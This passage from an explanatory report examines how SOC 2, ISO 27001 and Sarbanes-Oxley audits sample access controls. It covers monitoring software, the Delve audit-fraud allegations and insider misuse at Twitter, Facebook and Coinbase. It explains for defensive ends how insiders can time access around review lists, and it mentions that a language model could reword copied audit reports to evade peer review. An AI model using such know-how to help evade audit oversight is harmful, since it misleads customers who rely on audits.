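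The large firms disagree about whether to enlarge a sample after finding deviations. Two of the six firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues said they could double the sample and accept the control if they found no more deviations. With a first sample of 25, the bad control would pass under that rule about 9 percent of the time. Another firm said it typically didn't enlarge samples, because it would probably keep finding deviations. The nine-firm framework allows enlarging the sample only if the auditor believes the deviations are unrepresentative of the population.

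The tolerable deviation rate can matter more than the procedure. In a PCAOB example, an auditor tests 60 items with a tolerable rate of 5 percent. Finding no deviations would be acceptable, but with two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5 percent is too high. In Linford's example, a control passes with two deviations in 60 items. Both auditors can be right by their own standards, so a reader who sees "2 of 60" in a table of exceptions should decide what rate they would accept.

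Auditors should also look at the cause of a deviation. The PCAOB tells them to consider whether it came from carelessness, a misunderstanding or a deliberate act, and says a deliberate deviation ordinarily calls for wider inquiry. One administrator who backdated an approval is more worrying than two accounts closed late during a holiday week.

### Finding one wrongful account

All of this concerns how often a control fails. Someone worried about staff misuse may instead be concerned that a single person has access they shouldn't have, and random samples are very bad at finding that person.

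Suppose the 389 items are user accounts and exactly one is wrongful. The chance that a sample of 25 includes it is 25 divided by 389, or 6.4 percent. A sample of 60 raises the chance to 15.4 percent. To have at least a 90 percent chance of including it, the auditor would need to test 351 of the 389 accounts.

If there are *k* wrongful accounts among *N*, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one is:

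1 − [(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × …], with k fractions multiplied together

With three wrongful accounts, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − (364/389 × 363/388 × 362/387), or about 18 percent, so the auditor would still miss all three about 82 percent of the time.

One bad account in 389 is a deviation rate of about 0.26 percent, far below any tolerable rate in the survey. By the usual standard the control works, so an auditor who misses the account has not made a mistake. But the rate is a poor measure of the danger. A company that wrongly approves one small invoice loses a small amount of money, while one wrongful administrator account may be enough to copy every client's payroll.

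An auditor may also draw the right account and not recognise the problem. The account of the payroll clerk who kept the right to change bank details was one of 388 that managers decided to keep in June. A sample of 25 would have had about a 6 percent chance of including it. Even then, the auditor would probably have passed it, because her manager had reviewed and approved it. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and notes that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a problem.

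Auditors would do better to test user accounts according to their risk. The PCAOB says auditors testing financial figures should individually examine items for which accepting some sampling risk isn't justified, such as very large transactions. The same reasoning supports checking all 15 people who can change bank details and sampling only the rest. Software can sometimes test every account, though it has its own weaknesses.

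### Periods, gaps and visits

A sample can only support conclusions about the period it came from, and only a Type 2 report includes samples of how controls operated. AUASB's *ASAE 3402 Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organisation* (2017), a since-replaced Australian standard for reports on controls that affect customers' accounts, follows the international standard. It requires a Type 2 auditor to consider whether people with suitable competence and authority applied the controls consistently. It also requires the company's description to include relevant changes to the system during the period. These changes help readers see when a control was in place, since one introduced in May could not have operated in March.

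The company chooses the period that the report covers. According to Schneider Downs' *What Should You Consider When Determining SOC Report Testing Period*, the AICPA sets no minimum but suggests at least six months. The accounting firm Cherry Bekaert says that three months is the shortest period it typically sees, and that many companies choose it for their first Type 2 report to get the report as soon as possible.

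In a three-month audit period, a quarterly access review happens only once. The auditor can test every review in the period and still show only that the company managed it once, probably while preparing for its first audit. A yearly control might not run at all. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Should the Scope Period Be for My SOC 2 Type 2* notes that this isn't an exception if the control had no occasion to operate, although the report should mention it. For example, if nobody left during the period, the auditor has no evidence of how quickly the company closes leavers' accounts.

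Short periods are reasonable for a company that has just set up its controls, since the alternative is to make customers wait. They are harder to excuse in later years. Schneider Downs says in *What are a few of the most common misconceptions about SOC 2* that it allows three months for a first report and at least six after that, and that it encourages clients to have continuous twelve-month periods to avoid gaps.

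Suppose the payroll company's first report covers January to March and its second covers July to December. No auditor has tested anything from April to June, so two clean reports don't show a customer that the controls worked in those months. If the company had held no access review that quarter, neither auditor would have had to report it. Schellman, an audit firm, says that evidence from earlier periods also doesn't show that a control works in the current one.

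A report also doesn't cover the time between the end of its audit period and the day someone reads it. The period for OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report ends in June 2026, so a customer reading it in December has no audited evidence for the five months since. Companies often offer a "bridge letter" for this time, in which management says that nothing important has changed, but the auditor doesn't check the letter.

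Linford & Company says that most Type 2 reports cover twelve months, and that a report is most useful to a client when it overlaps with at least six months of the client's financial year. The advice about overlap is for clients whose own auditors need the report. For a client worried about staff access, it matters more whether there are gaps between the periods that successive reports cover.

An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years, but the certifier may not look at access reviews every year, because the annual surveillance audits are usually narrower than the full audits at the start and before renewal. The auditor can ask for records from earlier months, but the certificate includes no opinion on whether a particular control worked throughout those months. If managers stopped reviewing access just after one visit, the certifier might not discover it for a year, and customers would see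 the same valid certificate in the meantime.

### A control repaired before the year ends

In a Sarbanes-Oxley audit, the opinion applies to the last day of the financial year, so the date matters more than the period. Under paragraph B2 of AS 2201, the auditor needs evidence that the controls worked for a "sufficient period", which may be less than the whole year, but the PCAOB doesn't specify how many months that is.

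Under paragraph .53, if management replaces a faulty control before the year ends and the new one has run long enough to test, the auditor doesn't have to test the old one for the opinion on internal control. A company can therefore have poor access controls for much of the year and still receive a clean opinion. If the auditor follows the AICPA's suggestion to test two reviews of a quarterly control, the company would need to fix that control before the third-quarter review, because the auditor would want good reviews from both the third and fourth quarters.

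Suppose the payroll company is listed and its financial year ends on 31 December. It skips its access reviews from January to June, resumes them in July, and carries out the year's last two reviews properly. This history could look very different in each kind of report.

| Report | Would it show the missed reviews? |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1, as of 31 December | No. The auditor looks only at design on that date |
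| SOC 2 Type 2, January to December | Probably. An auditor who picks two of the four quarters at random has a one-in-six chance of choosing only the good ones |
| SOC 2 Type 2, July to December | No. Both missed reviews fall before the period |
| ISO 27001, surveillance audit in November | Not to customers, even if the certifier notices |
| Sarbanes-Oxley 404, as of 31 December | No, if the auditor accepts two good reviews as sufficient |

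The auditor still has to consider the first half of the year, because it also audits the accounts for the full twelve months. To rely on a control for that work, it needs evidence that the control worked throughout the period of reliance (paragraph B4). Without that evidence, it would have to test the figures themselves more extensively. The missed reviews might therefore make the audit more expensive, but an investor couldn't learn the reason from the opinion on internal control.

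A year-end opinion is defensible when someone can correct the damage from a failed control. It gives management a deadline for repairs, and investors mainly want to know whether they can trust the accounts, which the auditor checks separately. But if an employee used leftover access to copy clients' payroll files in March, repairing the control in July would not undo the copying.

Auditors also do much of their testing before the year ends. Paragraph .52 says that tests closer to the final date provide more evidence, as do tests over a longer period, and the auditor has to balance the two. If the auditor tests in September, paragraphs .55 and .56 require it to decide what further evidence it needs for the remaining months, based on the risk, the earlier results, the time left and whether anything may have changed. When the risk is low, asking questions may be enough, despite the usual rule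 against relying on inquiry alone. The auditor might then not look at another access list before giving its opinion as of 31 December.

### Access that falls between two lists

Even continuous audit periods leave gaps if the company itself checks access on only a few days. In a quarterly review, managers see an access list extracted on one day out of about 91.

Suppose an engineer receives administrator rights for three days at a random point in the quarter. The rights appear on the list only if they began on the day of the extract or on one of the two days before it. The chance of that is 3 in 91, or about 3 percent. If the engineer received such rights once every quarter, the chance of their appearing on at least one of the four lists would be about 12 percent.

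A two-hour grant has less than one chance in a thousand of being active when the list is extracted. Someone who knows that the company always extracts its list on the first of the month can avoid appearing on it, so even 3 percent may be too high an estimate for deliberate misuse.

Every such review could pass the auditor's tests, because the list would be complete for that day and the managers would have checked everyone on it. A larger sample of accounts from the list would make no difference, since the list covers only that day. To cover the other 90 days, the auditor has to sample from the record of every access grant.

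Under paragraph .61 of AS 2201, auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. A company could likewise extract some lists on unannounced dates. This would stop people from planning around the review, but each list would still have about a 3 percent chance of including any given three-day grant.

### The auditors' reply

Auditors could fairly object that these calculations treat each test in isolation. In a note to paragraph .46, the PCAOB says that the auditor gives an opinion on internal control as a whole and isn't responsible for gathering enough evidence to give one on each control. AS 2315 likewise tells auditors to weigh a sample together with the other evidence. An auditor might consider a sample of 25 access requests alongside a walkthrough, an inspection of the system's settings, interviews with managers and the results of earlier audits.

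Controls also overlap. Suppose the payroll company's procedure for leavers and its access review would each miss 10 percent of leavers' accounts on their own. If the two fail independently, together they miss only 1 percent. An auditor might therefore accept a fairly loose bound on each control's failure rate and still have good reason to think the two work well together. SOC 2 auditors can make the same argument, because they judge whether the controls together meet the company's commitments.

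This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that 25 items are the whole audit, but it depends on the other evidence being as strong as the auditor believes. When the FRC reviewed UK audits, it found that some teams had overestimated how much assurance their other procedures gave them, and so had picked too few items to support a conclusion. Teams seldom wrote down why they thought the other evidence was enough. The FRC looked at only a small number of audits, and its findings concern tests of figures in the accounts, but an auditor testing access has to make the same judgment.

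Two controls can also provide less protection together than they seem to. At the payroll company, both the leaver procedure and the access review might depend on HR records. If contractors are missing from those records, both controls can miss the same contractor, and the chance of that is much closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. A reader can check for this by asking what information each control uses, which often reveals more than asking for a larger sample.

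## Judging continuous monitoring, compliance software and the auditor

Software can check every leaver's account instead of a sample of 25. The auditor's choice of accounts then no longer affects the result, but the data the software receives and the people who write its rules still do. Many firms that sell such software also introduce their customers to auditors, and in 2026 this arrangement led to a public accusation of fraud and a series of warnings from the accountancy profession.

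### A rule for leavers

Continuous control monitoring is software that tests control settings or events automatically and often, usually checking all of them rather than a sample. A connector logs in to another system and copies its settings or events. A rule compares the copied data with company policy, and if the data doesn't match the policy, the software opens a ticket for someone to deal with.

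For example, the payroll company might have a policy that the IT team must disable every leaver's account within 24 hours. The software needs a connector to the HR system, which holds each person's employee number and leaving time, and another to the sign-on system, which holds each account's status and the time it was disabled. Every hour, the software matches the two lists by employee number and works out how long each leaver's account stayed open after they left. A leaver fails the check if their account was disabled more than 24 hours after they left, or is still open after 24 hours.

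Over a year, 80 people leave, 20 in each quarter, and the IT team closes one account late each quarter. A tester who checks five random leavers per quarter has a 75 percent chance of missing the late one in any quarter, and a 32 percent chance (0.75^4) of missing all four. The software should find all four. It also finds each one within an hour of the deadline, while someone can still close the account. The tester might not learn until late March about an account that stayed open for nine days in January. The speed probably does more to prevent misuse than the complete coverage does.

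Small choices in the rule can change the result. HR staff sometimes record late that someone has left, so the company has to decide whether the 24 hours start when the person leaves or when HR records the departure.

| Leaver | Left | HR recorded it | Account disabled | Hours since leaving | Hours since HR's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Monday 17:00 | Monday 17:00 | Tuesday 09:00 | 16 (pass) | 16 (pass) |
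| Sales manager | Friday 17:00 | Friday 17:00 | Monday 09:00 | 64 (fail) | 64 (fail) |
| Engineer | Monday 17:00 | Next Monday 10:00 | Next Monday 14:00 | 165 (fail) | 4 (pass) |
| Contractor | Monday 17:00 | Never | Never | Not tested | Not tested |

An IT team would reasonably prefer the second version, since it can't act on a departure that nobody has reported. But the engineer's case passes under that version even though her account stayed open for almost a week.

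### What the software cannot find

The contractor in the last row never triggers a failure, because the rule checks only people on HR's list of leavers. The software also misses systems it has no connector for. If it read only the sign-on system, it would also have passed the contractor whose separate payroll password still worked after the June access review. A 98 percent pass rate on the dashboard covers only the systems someone chose to connect.

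The software also can't judge whether access is justified. It can confirm that a manager approved the payroll clerk's right to change bank details, but not that she still needs it. A rule could flag rights unused for 90 days, which would help find forgotten access. It would not flag a clerk who was redirecting wages, because she would be using the right.

Some rules test very little. A rule called "quarterly access review completed" may check only that someone uploaded a file.

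A clean result also doesn't show that the rules are sound. If an administrator changes the limit from 24 hours to 72, the sales manager's failure is no longer reported. If the connector's password expires, some software may keep displaying the last successful result, so a green light can mean either that there were no failures or that no data arrived. Software that reads a setting once a day can also miss brief changes, just as a quarterly access list does.

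### Testing the rule and the data

The company runs the monitoring software, so its results are the company's evidence, not the auditor's. An auditor should do roughly the following before relying on them.

1. Read the rule, its exclusions and every change to it during the period, and compare them with the written policy.
2. Put invented leavers through a test copy. One account closes after 23 hours, one after 25, and one never closes. Another belongs to someone who left and was later rehired. The auditor writes down the correct answers beforehand.
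3. Compare the totals. If the HR system holds 80 leavers and the software tested 77, the auditor finds the other three. The software may have silently dropped people whose employee numbers didn't match.
4. Trace some records back to the HR and sign-on systems and compare the times. If one system uses New York time and the other uses London time, a five-hour error can turn 27 hours into 22.
5. Look for days when a connector wasn't working, and test the people who left on those days separately.
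6. Find out who can edit rules, add exclusions or close tickets. The IT staff who disable accounts shouldn't be able to hide their own delays.
7. Follow some failures through to the live system, to see whether anybody fixed them.

As with an ordinary permission check, the auditor needs to test each kind of case only once, provided nobody has changed the rule. The PCAOB's AS 2201 allows a version of this, called "benchmarking", which lets the auditor rely on an earlier test of an automated control if the control hasn't changed and the company has good controls over program changes, access and computer operations. The auditor's work therefore shifts from testing samples to checking who can change the software.

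For 80 leavers, the auditor could instead take both lists directly and do the subtraction in a spreadsheet. The auditor would still rely on HR's data, but not on the vendor's rule. Either way, the auditor should ask early how long the software keeps its results. If it stores only the current status of each test, a failure that somebody fixed in March won't appear in December.

Readers should be careful when comparing a monitored company with one that tests samples. The payroll company knows it closed 4 of 80 accounts late, and its SOC 2 report may say so. A company that closed a larger share late could have fewer exceptions in its report if the auditor's sample of 20 happened to include few or no late closures.

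### The allegations against Delve

Vendors of compliance software usually combine monitoring with policy templates, evidence storage and introductions to auditors. Two MIT students left university in 2023 to build one such vendor, Delve, which investors later valued at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, a former client using the pseudonym DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company wrote auditors' conclusions in advance and that audit firms signed them without real testing. Delve denies the allegations.

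The allegations rest largely on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft audit reports. In an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that human error had made the spreadsheet public. DeepDelver and people at other client companies converted the 575 linked files to text and searched them for repeated phrases. The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2, and 81 ISO 27001 forms.

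The same sentence about scanning laptops appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. This alone is weak evidence of fraud, because the sentence comes from the system description, which management writes, and small companies that buy the same software may well use the same wording.

The repeated test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports said that the auditor could not test the control on security incidents because there had been none, and the same word was missing from that sentence each time. All 259 also said that no customer had left and that there had been no significant changes to people or roles. Even if each company had a 95 percent chance of keeping every customer for the period, the chance that 259 separate companies all did so would be less than 2 in a million. The real number of companies is somewhat smaller, because some files seem to be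 duplicates or tests (one draft gives the client's name as "g"), but no plausible correction would make the pattern look like chance.

DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion before the client had described its system.

Delve first replied in *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that it does not issue reports. By its account, the platform gives customers a draft to edit, then licensed auditors "independently test controls" and issue the final version. Delve said that it expects overlapping language when companies adopt a standard set of controls, that auditors supply the templates, and that customers may choose their own auditor. DeepDelver calls the ready-made board minutes and forms fake evidence, but Delve described them as starting points for customers to edit.

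This explains the shared controls and descriptions fairly well, but not why a draft would contain test results before anybody had tested anything. If the auditors later replaced those results with their own, the drafts would be careless but mostly harmless, so the important comparison is between the drafts and the final reports. DeepDelver says they are identical apart from a digital signature, and gives two companies as examples. This is serious evidence about those two companies, but much weaker evidence about the several hundred others.

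IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) highlights the allegation most relevant to staff access, which is that reports marked controls as effective despite missing evidence for access reviews and logging. If this is true, a customer could have read the whole table of tests without learning anything about who had access to what.

DeepDelver also disputes how much monitoring the software did, saying most of its "integrations" were forms for uploading screenshots. Delve says it supports more than 120 automated integrations and subservices. A buyer can check this by asking which connectors would read data directly from their own systems.

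In April, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". Kaushik also said the evidence pointed to an attacker who had bought the product under false pretences, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign. DeepDelver's motives and methods may matter to a court, but they don't change how many files contain a given sentence. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. The Tech reports that one founder described this as "parting ways".

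Delve also became a defendant in a proposed class action in a federal court in Texas over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers (ComplianceHub, 2026). Attackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source program that Mercor used, and LiteLLM's maker had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. The plaintiffs allege that Delve produced at least 494 fabricated reports, which goes further than DeepDelver's count of draft files. ComplianceHub notes that the allegations are unproven and that Mercor was not a Delve customer. The plaintiffs may also find it hard to show that a better audit would have prevented the attack, since a company can have a password stolen even if its SOC 2 report is based on careful testing.

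### The accountancy profession's response

Auditors were worried about fast reports before the Delve story broke. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, reported that dozens of vendors were selling SOC 2 software, some promising results within weeks or even hours. The examiners it interviewed welcomed software that collects evidence directly from a client's systems, but objected to vendors that set unrealistic deadlines and send many clients to a few small audit firms. One examiner, Terry O'Brien of Schellman, said that anyone could compare five reports from such a firm and find them identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with these firms, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but a reader can easily check the claim.

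Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (April 2026) gives guidance on auditors' ties to vendors. It treats a concentration of referrals as a possible threat to independence, because an auditor that gets most of its clients from one vendor has a reason to keep that vendor happy, even if no money passes between them. It gives the same warning about vendors that set the auditor's deadline or have a contractual right to watch the audit work. Independence may be impaired if a vendor sells a package that includes the audit and controls the fee. An auditor should also be wary of a contract that makes it pay the vendor for access to evidence, because it might then be unable to get evidence it needs.

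A vendor whose own work is in scope may count as a "responsible party", and the auditor must then be independent of the vendor as well as the client. A vendor that advertises a "100% pass rate" can put the auditor in breach of the AICPA's code, because auditors are responsible for promotion that others do for them. If safeguards can't reduce a significant threat to an acceptable level, the auditor should decline or stop the work.

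The third step, in May, was guidance on peer review, in which another accounting firm checks a sample of a firm's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) says that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough to detect mass-produced work. If the timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may choose several engagements, often about five, from different partners. The reviewer compares the reports with each other and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes or tests. Engagements that don't follow professional standards in all material respects are "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its quality system or pay for outside reviews of finished work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the people leading scheduled reviews of firms that do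 SOC 2 work.

This check seems well suited to a firm that copies everything, since any five reports would reveal the copying. It would work less well if only one report in ten were a copy. The reviewer needs at least two copies to notice a match, and five random reports would include that many only about 8 percent of the time. A dishonest firm could also use a language model to reword each report at almost no cost. Reviewers will therefore have to rely more on the working papers, where an auditor who tested a system should have kept the access lists, the tickets and notes of awkward conversations.

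### Who checks the auditors

Each kind of audit has its own system for checking the people who carry it out.

| | SOC 2 | Sarbanes-Oxley 404 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Another accounting firm, through peer review | PCAOB inspectors | An accreditation body |
| How often | Usually every three years | Yearly for firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, otherwise at least every three years | Usually every year |
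| Who pays for the check | The firm under review | Listed companies and brokers, through a levy | The certification body |
| What an outsider can learn | The overall result, if the firm shares it | Published findings, without naming the audited companies | Whether the body is accredited, and for which standards |

Peer review is the weakest of these on independence, because the firm under review normally chooses and pays its reviewer. The AICPA's "enhanced oversight" programme partly addresses this by having an expert re-examine the reviewer's work on a particular engagement. Reviews also happen only every three years, so a firm reviewed in early 2026 might not face the new comparison of SOC 2 reports until 2029. AICPA reviewers can order corrections, but only a state accountancy board can take away a licence.

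PCAOB inspectors don't depend on the firms for their fees, and they publish much more. But their inspections cover audits of listed companies and brokers, not SOC 2 work. The PCAOB also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control system private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

The four largest firms' deficiency rate fell from 20 to 8 percent in 2025. The firms may have improved, but inspectors choose different audits each year, and the PCAOB warns in its inspection reports that results aren't necessarily comparable over time. The PCAOB's leadership also changed during 2025, and inspectors could have become more lenient. To separate these explanations, the PCAOB would need to have the same people regrade some of the 2024 and 2025 audits. Until then, the individual findings about a firm are more useful than its rate, especially findings about access controls or untested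 data.

Accreditation bodies such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States check ISO certifiers. Their assessors examine a certifier's procedures and files, and watch its auditors work on some visits. But accreditation is generally voluntary, so a company can buy an ISO 27001 certificate from a certifier that nobody has assessed. A reader can check by looking for the accreditation body's mark on the certificate and then confirming in that body's directory that the certifier is accredited for ISO 27001 specifically.

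In all three regimes, the audited company pays for the audit. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a listed US company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, must appoint the auditor and set its pay. This makes the auditor somewhat less dependent on the managers whose controls it tests. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 have no equivalent rule, so the manager who runs the access reviews may also choose the auditor, negotiate the price and decide whether to hire the same firm next year.

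### Questions for the auditor

Someone commissioning an audit can ask these questions before signing a contract. A customer who has only received a report may need the audited company's permission to ask the auditor, because auditors owe their clients confidentiality. Several of the questions build on advice from the Journal of Accountancy and IANS.

1. Who designed the tests, and who wrote the results? IANS recommends getting written confirmation that the auditors designed and carried out their own tests. It is also worth asking for the date on which the first draft of the results existed.
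2. Did a software vendor introduce you to this company, and what share of your SOC 2 clients come from that vendor? The auditor should also say who set the fee and the deadline.
3. How many SOC 2 reports did you sign last year, and how many people did the work? Ten examiners who each work 220 days a year and produce 1,000 reports can spend an average of 2.2 working days on each.
4. What did you test here that you didn't test at your last client? An auditor who assessed this company's risks should have a specific answer.
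5. Which results came from monitoring software, and how did you check its rules and data? The answer should cover systems without a connector and days when a connector failed.
6. For access reviews, leavers and administrators, how many items did you test and how did you choose them? Asking staff is not enough for any of these tests.
7. When was your last peer review, what was the result, and how many SOC 2 engagements did the reviewer examine? For a 404 auditor, read the PCAOB's latest inspection report on the firm instead. For an ISO certifier, check the accreditation.

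A large customer can also make the same kind of comparison as the peer reviewers. A bank with 200 suppliers probably holds several SOC 2 reports from the same audit firm, and one of its staff could compare five of them in an afternoon. Shared wording in the lists of controls is normal, but if the reports on five unrelated suppliers have the same sample sizes, the same untested controls and the same grammatical mistakes in the auditor's results, the bank should ask to see some of the underlying evidence.

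## What staff misuse at audited companies shows

A careful and independent auditor can still give a clean opinion to a company whose staff are misusing its systems. This can happen in four main ways. At the payroll company, a clerk might copy clients' files from a server that was outside the audit's scope. She might get past a control that the auditor tested and found running as designed, but that was too weak to stop her. She might use access her job requires for a purpose her employer forbids. Or the control that should have stopped her might not have been operating, and the auditor's sample might not have included the lapse.

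It is worth working out what went wrong before blaming the audit. A clerk could still misuse access she needs if the audit's scope were wider, and a weak control would stay weak however many items the auditors tested.

### Twitter employees and the Saudi government

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Twitter, now X, to run an information security programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years. The order followed a 2009 hack in which intruders could send false messages from any user's account. The order required Twitter to consider internal as well as external risks, so the assessors had to look at misuse by staff.

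Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. According to Collins (2026), this job gave him access to a tool that could retrieve users' private details. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* reports that a Saudi official began bribing him in December 2014, first with a watch Abouammo later valued at $42,000 and then with two $100,000 payments. He repeatedly looked up information about several accounts, including one belonging to an influential critic of the Saudi royal family.

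In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts and acquitted him on five, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that prosecutors had brought one charge in the wrong place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). That charge was about a false invoice, so the ruling doesn't affect the evidence of what he looked up.

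The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, was an engineer who helped keep the site running. WNYC's *2 Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying For Saudi Arabia* quotes the criminal complaint, which alleges that he accessed the data of more than 6,000 users without authorisation between 21 May and 18 November 2015. Saudi police had already asked Twitter for information about at least 33 of those usernames. This remains an allegation, because the 2022 verdict covered only Abouammo.

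PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Twitter, Inc.'s Information Security Program* covers the two years to 12 September 2015. PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, concluded that the programme had worked well enough throughout to give reasonable assurance that users' private information was safe. Abouammo's first lookups and 115 of the 182 days of Alzabarah's alleged access fell within those two years. PwC signed the report on 11 November 2015, a week before the alleged access ended.

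All the controls, tests and results are redacted in the published copy, so an outsider can't tell whether PwC tested the lookup tool. PwC wrote that it had added information wherever it found an exception, so the full report may list exceptions.

Abouammo had legitimate access and used it improperly. An access review would have confirmed that he needed the tool for his job. Alzabarah's case is harder to classify. An engineer who maintains servers may need powerful rights, but it is less obvious why he would need to look up users' phone numbers. If he didn't, Twitter's access rules were too broad, and an auditor could have questioned them.

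Log review had a better chance of catching the engineer, who looked up six thousand users in 182 days. That is about 33 a day, which would be normal for a support agent but odd for someone who maintains servers. In its account of Abouammo's trial, the Justice Department doesn't explain how the lookups were discovered.

### The 2020 takeover of Twitter accounts

On 15 July 2020, intruders used Twitter's support tools to take over users' accounts. According to Twitter (2020), they had tricked several employees over the phone and used their credentials to log in, getting past two-factor authentication. They targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven.

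Some of the group used the accounts to defraud other users, and some sold access to the accounts. One participant agreed to pay $10,000 for one account and later received a five-year sentence that also covered other crimes, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*).

Twitter says it noticed the same day, but this is weak evidence that its monitoring worked, because the intruders were posting publicly from other people's accounts. The prosecutors date the intruders' first access to the tools to early July, so it may have gone unnoticed for some days.

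By then EY was the assessor, and its *Independent Assessor's Transmittal Letter on Twitter's Information Security Program* covers September 2019 to September 2021. EY agreed with Twitter's management that the programme had worked well enough throughout. It also agreed that Twitter had assessed the risk of "unauthorized administrative control of the Twitter system", which fairly describes the takeover ten months into the period. The legible parts of the letter don't mention the takeover. About 70 legible test results read "No deviation noted" and no legible result records a deviation, but redactions hide the controls that EY was testing.

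EY very probably knew about the attack. It held regular briefings at which Twitter's security staff discussed breaches, and decided after each one whether to change its tests. Twitter cut back access to its support tools after the attack, and accepted slower customer support as a result. EY could reasonably have given Twitter credit for that. But EY's opinion covers the whole two years, so a reader would expect at least a sentence on why the attack didn't change it, though that sentence may have been redacted.

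Twitter's limits on access seem to have been in force but too weak. They partly worked, because some of the employees whom the intruders first tricked had no rights to the account tools, and the intruders had to find others who did. But one support employee's credentials were apparently enough to take over a well-known account. Requiring a second employee to approve changes to such accounts might have stopped many of the takeovers. An access review would not have helped, because Twitter intended its support staff to have the tools.

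The tests may also have been fairly light. EY lists inquiry, observation and inspection as its methods, and PwC had used the same three. Neither lists re-performance, which the PCAOB ranks as the strongest kind of test.

Twitter's former head of security, Peiter Zatko, later made a much broader complaint. Zatko joined after the takeover, and Twitter fired him in January 2022. He alleged that about half of the company's 10,000 staff could reach live systems and user data, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. Bloomberg News' *Twitter Auditors Missed Security Lapses Whistleblower Later Called ‘Egregious’* (2022) set these allegations beside EY's clean conclusion. Twitter called them inaccurate. It also cited its outside audits in its defence and said that Zatko had taken no part in them, as reported in KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*

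That last point helps Twitter less than it may have intended, because EY's report names Zatko as the head of the organisation that included the security team, which made him an obvious person to interview. The list of interviews is redacted.

If Zatko was right about access, EY may have tested poorly, or Twitter's criteria may have allowed half the staff to have that access. The second explanation is quite possible because, according to EY, Twitter's management developed the criteria, using an ISO standard and some additions of its own. EY says it then checked that the criteria were relevant, objective, measurable and complete.

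### Facebook's privacy assessments

The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a useful comparison because the FTC had ordered similar assessments at Facebook, though the scandal did not involve Facebook's staff. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on 87 million users that an outside developer had collected through an app. The collection ran from 2014 to 2016, according to *FOIA Cases*, a page by EPIC, a privacy group that obtained the assessments under freedom of information law.

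PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme for the two years to February 2017 and found that its privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" (EPIC, 2018). MIT Technology Review noted that Facebook had learned of the Cambridge Analytica problem in late 2015, and that it wasn't known whether anyone had told PwC.

Facebook probably got a clean result because its controls over developers worked as designed but did too little to check what developers did with the data afterwards. It is less likely that outside apps were out of scope, because the FTC's order dealt with what Facebook told users about third parties' access to their data and the steps it took to check those third parties. If Facebook kept the incident from PwC, the assessor also lacked the best clue to the weakness in those controls. EY's regular briefings at Twitter were a sensible safeguard against this, and someone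 commissioning an audit can ask for the same.

### Coinbase's bribed support agents

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' data, then used the data to deceive those customers. Coinbase estimated that the incident could cost it up to $400 million (Dissent, 2025, *Coinbase says hackers bribed staff to steal customer data*). It affected 69,461 people (BeyondMachines, 2025).

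At least some of the agents worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing company. TaskUs told Fortune (2025) that it had identified two people who illegally accessed a client's information, and that the same criminals had reached other suppliers of that client. TaskUs dismissed staff in January 2025, less than a month after Coinbase discovered the theft. In a lawsuit Fortune later covered, customers' lawyers allege that one agent in India began stealing data in September 2024. If so, the theft continued for roughly three or four months before Coinbase found it.

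Coinbase received an extortion email on 11 May and told regulators and customers about the leak on 14 May, about four months after learning of it, according to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase delayed revealing data breach that may cost up to $400M*, which cites Reuters.

Support agents have to open customers' records to answer their questions, so the bribed agents were mostly misusing access they legitimately had. A quarterly access review would have let every one of them keep that access. A company can limit the damage by letting an agent open a record only while that customer has a request open. An auditor can test for misuse by comparing the records each agent opened with that agent's support tickets.

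It isn't clear which attestation or certificate, if any, covered the support centre at the time. A customer with a SOC 2 report from a company like Coinbase should check whether the report excludes the outsourcing firm's controls.

### Two cases at AI developers

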